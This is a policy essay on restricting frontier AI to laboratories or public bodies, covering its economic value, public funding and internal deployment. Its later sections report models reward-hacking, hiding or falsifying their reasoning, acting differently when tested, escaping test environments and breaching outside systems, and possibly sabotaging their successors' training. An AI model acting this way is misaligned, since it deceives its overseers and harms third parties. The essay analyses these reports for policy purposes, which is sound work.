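Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. Economists instead use consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount formed a demand curve, and the area under it gave the average value.

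That average rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and twelve months, the later figure comes to $172 billion a year. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025.

A minority of users account for most of the $172 billion. The median value in March was about $11 a month, and if every user valued AI at that amount, the total would be roughly $16 billion. How often someone used AI was the strongest predictor of how much they valued it. The estimate may be too low, because 12 per cent of people refused to give up AI even for $500 and the researchers counted no value above that. It may also be too high, because nobody had to give it up in practice. The estimate doesn't include companies' profits or harms such as dependence.

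Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. A government would put a sum of this size at risk if it withdrew every chatbot, but not if it stopped only the sale of new models, because the people surveyed were valuing access to any AI tool, including free ones.

### More code, less extra software

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects on work, because programmers adopted it early and their systems record what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

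The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 before the announcement. But some of that growth would probably have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience.

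The company also paid more for each change. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. He and colleagues found no sign that people were splitting their work to meet the target, but they had no measure of what the extra code was worth.

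Demirer, Musolff and Yang came closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

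| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra code can substitute for that human effort, and get an elasticity of 0.25, which means very poorly. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what this implies. If code (C) and human work (H) matter equally, output (Y) is

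Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With C and H both starting at 1, multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. If a tool also made the human stage 50 per cent more productive, output would rise by 80 per cent. A stronger model that only wrote code faster would therefore add almost nothing here, while one that people could trust to check its own work might add a great deal.

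Finished software has value only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch didn't increase. Either many of these apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Large companies may build useful software that never appears in a public marketplace, so the study misses some of the benefit.

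Companies show a similar gap between using AI and earning more from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Earnings can miss a real benefit, since competition may force firms to pass it on to customers as lower prices. They may also lag while firms reorganise, as Ding's account of earlier technologies would predict.

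### Discoveries from restricted systems

AlphaFold is the best-established case of an AI system benefiting the public without a mass market. In 2020 it won a blind contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of 90 roughly comparable to experimental results.

AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure it predicts. In the predictions for human proteins that DeepMind published in 2021, 58 per cent of the amino acids, the units that make up a protein, were scored as confident. Some confident predictions were later found to differ from experimental results, so biologists treat them as strong hypotheses to test. Most of the 200 million proteins in the database have no experimental structure.

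By Google DeepMind's own count, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold by late 2025, though someone who used the database once may not have discovered anything with it. That is still a very large number for a tool most of the public has never needed. But those researchers could use AlphaFold because DeepMind released it widely, so its success is poor evidence for keeping a system inside one institution.

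DeepMind tried a more restricted release with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. In May 2024 it withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit on predictions. Many scientists objected that they couldn't test the published claims or use the system fully in their own work. DeepMind gave academics the code in November, after other groups had begun building their own versions.

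Mathematics has a purer example of publishing results without the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

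Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that the result is new or important. Mathematicians have to check the other main results by reading them. Press accounts differ on whether the results have outside approval. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them.

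Outsiders have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, much more thoroughly. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who developed the proof with Claude, released it as Lean code on 20 November. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the proof and the code's statement of the problem, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had verified the proof on his own computer and seen at least three other verifications (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

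The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, which many other results depend on. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require a solution to be published and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny.

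The proof is more certain than how much credit the unreleased model deserves for it. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and later reports identified it as an internal one. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude carried it through. OpenAI says nearly every one of its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. It hasn't published the prompts, and Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

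Mathematicians might also have reached some of these results with tools already on sale. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the route he and Alpöge were already taking with Codex and Claude. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 agents, so its money may have mattered as much as a better model.

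### The added value of the strongest model

Customers' choices give some idea of who would miss the strongest model. In February 2026, Anthropic's paying customers could choose among three classes of model. Opus was the most capable and used up their allowance fastest. They chose it for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. Anthropic found that the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 an hour that workers earn for a type of task, and by nearly twice that among programmers who use Claude through the API.

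By the middle of the year the difference between products was much larger. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus handled 54 per cent of sessions in Claude Code but only 10 per cent of conversations in its chat and office products. Price and default settings explain some of this gap, since many people who chat with Claude pay nothing. But the gap suggests that a ban on selling the strongest models would hurt programmers and other specialists far more than people with everyday requests, such as for a recipe.

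Better product design can also substitute for a better model. People gave Claude more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in chat, even when both used the same model. Anthropic concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model. If the law stopped companies from selling newer models, they could still improve the tools around the existing ones, and users could still get better at using both.

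In surveys of consumer surplus, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. If better models caused the whole increase, leaving Americans with the models of July 2025 would have cost the 115 million users of March 2026 about $37 billion a year, or around a fifth of the total. The true figure is probably lower, because people also found more uses for AI as they got used to it. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, although developers kept releasing stronger models. The July survey may have been too early to show the effect of that summer's releases, and a small change between two surveys could be due to chance.

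Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Typical users may therefore see the leading models as interchangeable. If so, they would lose little by using one a few months old. The average hides the minority who value AI most, and nobody asked them how much an older model would be worth.

The productivity studies can't isolate the effect of the newest models either. He and colleagues found that output rose after each of the three Claude releases during their data collection, but they found an equally large effect when they tested an invented release date in a month with no new model. Demirer and colleagues' estimated increase in commits was 40 per cent with autocomplete and 180 per cent with all three kinds of tool, but the generations of tools differ in both the model and the product.

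In research, some problems can be solved only with the strongest model. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was using on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a proof, and three months later Alpöge had one. A programme for vetted mathematicians could capture most of this kind of benefit, because mathematicians are few and easy to identify. It would do less for an inventor or a small business that learns it needs the strongest model only after trying it.

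A better survey would ask people how much they would have to be paid to use last year's model for a month, rather than to give up AI altogether. Developers could also study the interruptions of 2026. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days while Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the company could compare what its customers finished before, during and after the shutdown, especially the customers who had relied on Fable 5 most. That would measure the immediate loss, but not what firms would have learned to do with the model over several years.

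## Whether public institutions could replace commercial developers

A law that stopped companies from selling their strongest models would cut off money that helps pay for new ones. A public laboratory that took over the work would need other funding, and governments currently spend far less on AI than companies do.

### What companies and governments spend

Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they can be much higher than what a fast-growing company has earned.

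The companies that own the largest data centres spend much more than this. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $515 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from January to September, and expects $720–740 billion for the whole year. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives a lower nine-month total of $496.7 billion, perhaps because it treats leased equipment differently. Both totals include more than spending on frontier AI, since much of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing.

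In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate NAIRR and announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the hubs would pool resources to reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

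The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is larger and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

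The European Union wants up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan is worth €30 billion, but that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch in July. That is also the most the EU would pay in the first phase under the limits given in InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026), which are €100 million for each of four smaller sites and €200 million for each of three larger ones. EU countries would add public money, and private investors would provide at least 65 per cent of the total. By the end of July, 18 of the 27 governments had pledged a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

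The table compares these sums with the four companies' third-quarter capital spending, which was about $2.3 billion a day. It uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| Programme | Amount | Status | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR coordination centre | $35 million over five years | Awarded | 22 minutes |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | Announced | 1 hour |
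| Genesis Mission in 2027 | About $468 million | Senate draft | 5 hours |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | About €1 billion | Committed | 12 hours |
| Genesis Mission, all agencies | Over $5 billion | Committed | 2 days |
| EU gigafactories, all public money | Up to €10 billion | Planned | 5 days |

The companies have already spent their money, while most of the public money is still only planned or promised. The EU is due to choose the European sites in early 2027, and they are due to open within 18 months of that decision. Most of the public funding would come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

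### Who would pay for the next model

The financing argument against a laboratory-only rule is that customers pay for progress. Sales cover part of the cost of the next model, and investors cover the rest because they expect further sales. If companies lost their customers, taxpayers would have to replace both sources of funding or accept slower progress.

Companies already depend on investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, while they generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta plans to raise $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Investors would be less willing to buy these securities if the law forbade the companies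 to sell the models the money pays for.

The loss would affect some developers more than others. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could keep developing models for their own use. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of income. A ban on sales could therefore leave frontier development to the richest technology companies, unless it also covered internal use.

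A public laboratory wouldn't need to match the companies' whole budget. It would serve thousands of scientists instead of a billion chatbot users, and a single project would avoid the cost of several companies training similar models. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016, and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. The Genesis commitments would cover a few runs at that price. But if costs kept growing at that rate, a run that cost $1 billion would cost about $14 billion three years later, and the laboratory would also have to pay for staff and for the experiments that precede each run.

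Governments have paid for projects on this scale before. The Apollo programme cost the United States about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $300 billion in today's money. Congress funded it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and cut the budget once that looked achievable. An AI laboratory would need steady funding for longer, and Congress has so far been reluctant to give Genesis even $1.2 billion.

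Many supporters of restriction, including Aguirre, favor it partly because it would slow progress. If they are right about the danger, a rule that makes frontier models harder to finance achieves part of its purpose.

However, a shortage of money would slow safety and medical research along with everything else, unless the government protected their budgets. Foreign companies could also keep selling models and investing the proceeds, and a government set on military AI would pay for it anyway. People who want a slowdown therefore have more reason to seek a direct limit on development than a ban on sales.

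Narrow scientific systems are much easier to finance. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on computing power equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips, which a well-funded university could afford. Supporters of restriction can therefore hope for some scientific breakthroughs on a modest budget, but not those that need a stronger general model.

### A public model open to everyone

Public provision differs from keeping AI in laboratories because a public body could build a model for everyone to use and still let companies sell their own.

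Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for government-built AI models in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They expected AI assistants to learn almost everything about their users while serving the interests of the companies that made them. A government programme could answer to voters on matters such as privacy and the use of copyrighted data, and small businesses could build products on its models. They thought the programme would be affordable because the government could concentrate on the models and leave chips, data centres and most applications to companies.

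They also considered having the government buy or license private models, which would be cheaper. They rejected this because the public would still know little about how companies trained the models and have no control over the training. They accepted that public AI might be worse and improve more slowly, but thought wider access would make up for this.

*Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier, 2024) presents the public option as a counterbalance to companies rather than a replacement for them. Like the postal service, it would guarantee access for everyone and give private competitors a standard to beat. It could do this without having the best model. Typical users don't seem to have a strong preference among the leading chatbots, so many might be content with a public model somewhat behind the frontier.

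A public option would do little to prevent misuse, especially if the government published the weights. But Schneier expects a public agency to decide how to license access for sensitive uses such as policing and medicine, so his proposal would be compatible with tiered access.

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they had built in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Outside researchers can therefore study how training shaped the model's behavior, which they couldn't do with the weights alone.

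A standard approximation for the number of calculations used in training (C) shows how large the project was:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six calculations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier, and a sixteenth of the 10^26 calculations in China's draft definition of its most advanced models.

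Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, but the Swiss team's own tests also placed Apertus well behind the frontier. It was close to Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, by then over a year old, on general knowledge and language, and weaker than the best open models at mathematics and programming. Apertus shows that universities can build a useful, fully documented model on a public supercomputer, but not that they could replace the companies at the frontier.

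### What universities can build and study

Universities once built most of the largest AI models. Industry's share rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Companies also recruited nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. By 2022, companies had built or helped to build the leading model on 90 per cent of the 20 benchmarks Brookings examined.

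These figures are old, but later ones show the same pattern. Stanford University's AI Index attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry. More computing power alone wouldn't reverse this, since a university would also have to compete with companies for staff. Brookings suggests paying leading academics more and admitting more foreign researchers.

Universities have kept a larger role in research than in building models. In 2020, 62 per cent of papers at the leading AI conferences had no industry co-author. Researchers with the hardware to run an open-weight model can also examine its internals, retrain it and publish what they find. The best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the closed ones, so academics can study systems fairly close to the frontier as long as developers keep publishing weights.

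Academics can usually see only a closed model's answers, so they can test whether it gives biased advice but can't trace the bias to its training or internal workings unless the developer lets them. A law could give approved researchers deeper access, perhaps through the controlled service that Shevlane proposed, for much less than the cost of a public frontier model.

Existing public programmes mostly help researchers build specialised systems. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases from more than 134 million images paired with text. The latest Genesis awards, worth $159 million, include projects on fusion energy, rare-earth extraction and chip design, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Hassabis wanted AI to do similar work before it became a consumer product, but these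 projects are running alongside the mass market.

The programmes also depend on the companies they would have to replace. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia are partners in NAIRR, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), and companies give Genesis access to their models. If a government ended commercial development, it would have to replace those contributions before its own researchers could continue as they do now.

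### The NSFNET precedent

The internet is a more encouraging example of public institutions building an important technology. From 1986 NSF ran NSFNET, which linked its supercomputer centres and soon universities across the United States. Merit Network, a group of Michigan universities, operated the main long-distance lines, the backbone, from 1987 with IBM and MCI.

NSF let people use the backbone for research and education, including work by companies that supported open research, but not for ordinary business. These rules kept a public subsidy for its intended purpose. They also helped create a market, because companies that wanted to carry commercial traffic had to build their own long-distance networks. *A Brief History of the Internet*, written by several of the internet's designers, says that NSF intended this result. NSF also encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers,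 whose payments would lower costs for universities.

Public funding contributed more than the restriction did. NSF required its network to use TCP/IP, the internet's shared communication rules, while computer companies were promoting their own incompatible systems. The backbone connected about 200 networks in 1988 and more than 50,000 in 1995. In 1993 one of NSF's supercomputer centres released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular.

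Restricting the early internet to researchers didn't make it safe. In November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University, who had legitimate access, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled several thousand of them. By most accounts he hadn't meant to cause so much damage.

In 1992 Congress allowed NSF to support networks that carried commercial traffic if this would also benefit research. NSF shut down its backbone in April 1995, and private carriers took over the traffic. These carriers had the money and the incentive to connect households, which had never been NSF's job. The number of internet users worldwide grew from about 16 million at the end of 1995 to around 360 million five years later. Much of that growth came from companies selling connections, computers and online services to the public.

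NSFNET is therefore a good precedent for a government that wants to develop a technology before the market does, but a weaker one for replacing an existing market. NSF paid roughly $58 million towards the backbone over the life of Merit's award, an amount the four largest technology companies together now spend on capital investment in under 40 minutes. NSF also did not have to shut down a thriving consumer industry, whereas a government restricting AI would. It could let private carriers take over gradually because each new user made the network more useful and there was little risk that any one of them would cause a disaster.

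## Whether a model is safer when only its makers use it

Keeping the strongest models inside the companies that build them would need no public money and no new institution. People who spoke to Mills in November 2026 said that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the companies can safely release their most advanced models, and that some see internal use as the answer.

Their doubts come largely from two technical problems. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for passing a test. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version.

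OpenAI has reported a milder form of the second problem in a model it did release. In one of its tests, misbehaviour fell from 18.8 per cent of outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and it began to recognise when testers were watching and to change its explanations. The lower rate is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested.

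Mills's report relies on unnamed sources and gives no test results for the unreleased models. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. Anthropic seems to have had little reason to want investors to hear, in the month it went public, that it might be unable to sell its best models, although companies can benefit from a reputation for having dangerously powerful technology.

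Neither company told Mills that internal use would solve the problem. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model.

OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, reportedly because the model behaved deceptively. OpenAI calls this a delay and may still release the model. Withholding it protects customers from being deceived, but OpenAI's staff would face the same behaviour if they used it.

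### What internal use leaves in place

Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger of misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the weights or breaks into the company's systems.

Employees can still misuse a model that only its makers use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers who test models often work with versions that lack the public safeguards. A malicious employee could use such a version to organise an attack, or give a model's weights to a foreign government.

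A model can also act against its instructions when nobody intends harm. This could do lasting damage if the model is helping to build its successor. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Transformer describes how a model could falsify experimental results or steer researchers towards useless ideas without attracting attention. The next model might then inherit faults that its makers didn't know about.

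A developer can supervise its own staff much more closely than a billion customers, but it doesn't always do so. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often failed to put internal safeguards in place (reported in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with many of their normal safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that contained answers to the test. The Korea Times' *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026) adds that the breach went undetected for days and apparently spread to a second company. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models also compromised Australian and Canadian government computer systems.

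A day before describing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had published its own test results online, although the company had told it to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew that model. Models from Anthropic also got out of their test environments in 2026.

Some of this evidence comes from unusual conditions. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities, and had given them a hacking task. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the models were acting of their own volition, and argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. That is a reasonable objection to calling the incident a rebellion, but it doesn't make internal use safer, because Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether the cause was the model's goals or OpenAI's poor precautions.

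The version of Sol that attacked Hugging Face was an internal one without the safeguards of the version OpenAI had released to the public a few days earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers. A ban on selling the aircraft would not have protected those people.

For any one model, internal use alone should be safer than release. Developers test models internally before releasing them, so a released model carries the risks of internal use as well as the risk of misuse by customers. The incidents don't show that release is safer. The argument for release depends on the long-term effects of secrecy, especially if a company uses hidden models to build stronger ones faster than outsiders realise.

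### How far ahead the internal models are

The best public evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

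METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. It estimates that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from using AI in the research itself, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this number is very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

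People outside the labs can easily miss the acceleration in AI development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

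Anthropic's August risk report also compared Model 2 with released models on a test of how well they could substitute for the company's researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, so the test isn't a simple measure of general ability, but Model 2's lead over both is substantial.

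Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or 5.4 points if he allows for the period when Fable 5 was offline. He counts an internal model from the date most employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if a small team had it earlier.

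Points on an index don't translate directly into months. If a developer's models improve steadily by r points a month and it releases each one L months after staff begin using it, the gap in points is

G = r × L

Suppose the models improve by 1 point a month and the delay is five months. The gap is then 5 points. If progress doubles to 2 points a month, the same delay produces a gap of 10 points, and the developer would have to halve the delay to two and a half months to keep the gap at 5. (These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the effect.)

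METR's figures have their own weaknesses. AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at messier work, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR also assessed only Anthropic, so Mills's claim about OpenAI's models still depends on her sources.

### Should developers use only what they release?

Brinton would allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own research. He thinks the delay between internal use and release hides what is happening and worsens the race between developers. Under his rule, companies could keep earning money, and he expects the United States would keep its lead over China. He accepts that the rule alone wouldn't slow development enough.

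In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes requiring at least 90 days of public use before a model can help build its successor. He is amending a proposal by Dario Amodei for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which doesn't require the developer to release the model during that time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

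Patel expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. Releasing a model takes work, such as building filters, preparing cloud services and training the model to make presentations, that doesn't help the company's own research. He cites an estimate from a leaked letter that Anthropic itself now accounts for roughly a third of Claude use, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. If a company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first, serving today's customers becomes a distraction.

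Patel's rule would prevent a company from pursuing that strategy without releasing its models to the public. Governments and voters would see what the models could do before the next generation existed, and millions of users would find faults that the company's staff had missed. Preparing a release would also slow development, which he considers an advantage.

He argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public must also be too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he doesn't trust them to catch a group of models corrupting the next one's training data. This is persuasive when the same monitoring has to catch both. But a model could follow its developer's instructions reliably and still be easy for a skilled criminal to trick. It would be unsafe to sell, but Anthropic's researchers might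 be able to use it fairly safely because they aren't trying to trick it.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's essay convincing but suspects that trouble-free public use wouldn't prove much about a model's safety in AI research either. A customer asking for travel advice gives a model no opportunity to interfere with its successor's training. Patel would even let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep that help from foreign competitors, so the public couldn't test the ability that worries him most. He would also let Anthropic use Mythos internally once it had released Fable, although the two have different safeguards.

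More seriously, the rule could push developers to release unsafe models. Each week of extra safety testing would delay a developer's next model as well as its sales, so the company would have more reason to decide that its safeguards were ready. Patel says developers should take whatever time they need, but a company racing its competitors can't be relied on to do so. The rule would need an independent reviewer with the power to block a release. Even then, a developer might satisfy the rule with a public version so expensive or slow that hardly anyone used it.

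*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests a smaller audience. A developer that used a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at other developers. This would involve much less danger from criminals and bring in people who know what to look for. But the public would learn little, and competitors could use the model to catch up. Developers would probably resist, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude in August 2025.

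A developer could also close the gap by restricting its own use. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows internal use and development. Anthropic has partly done this. Global News reported on 30 November that it had paused general releases of new frontier models, postponed the full internal deployment of one, and delayed training its next model from November to at least January. But its staff can still use the unreleased models they already have. When a model's safeguards are weak, restricting internal use is better than Brinton's rule because it doesn't force a dangerous model onto the market. However, someone outside the company must confirm that internal use has slowed.

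### Would a public laboratory be different?

A model that can escape a company's test environment could also escape a government's. Public ownership has not prevented accidents with other dangerous materials. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright that a publicly funded research institute shared with a vaccine company, and it infected farms in southern England. Investigators thought the virus most likely escaped through leaking drains that both organisations used.

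A military laboratory could be more secure than most companies, but a university would have fewer engineers to protect its computers. Amodei said delaying the next model had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A university with the same model would need to do comparable work on a much smaller budget.

Patel's argument about incentives would still apply to the laboratory, even though it would have no customers to lose. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide a conflict with another country would want its laboratory to use each model to build the next as quickly as possible. And if the laboratory never released anything, the public would have no products from which to judge the laboratory's progress.

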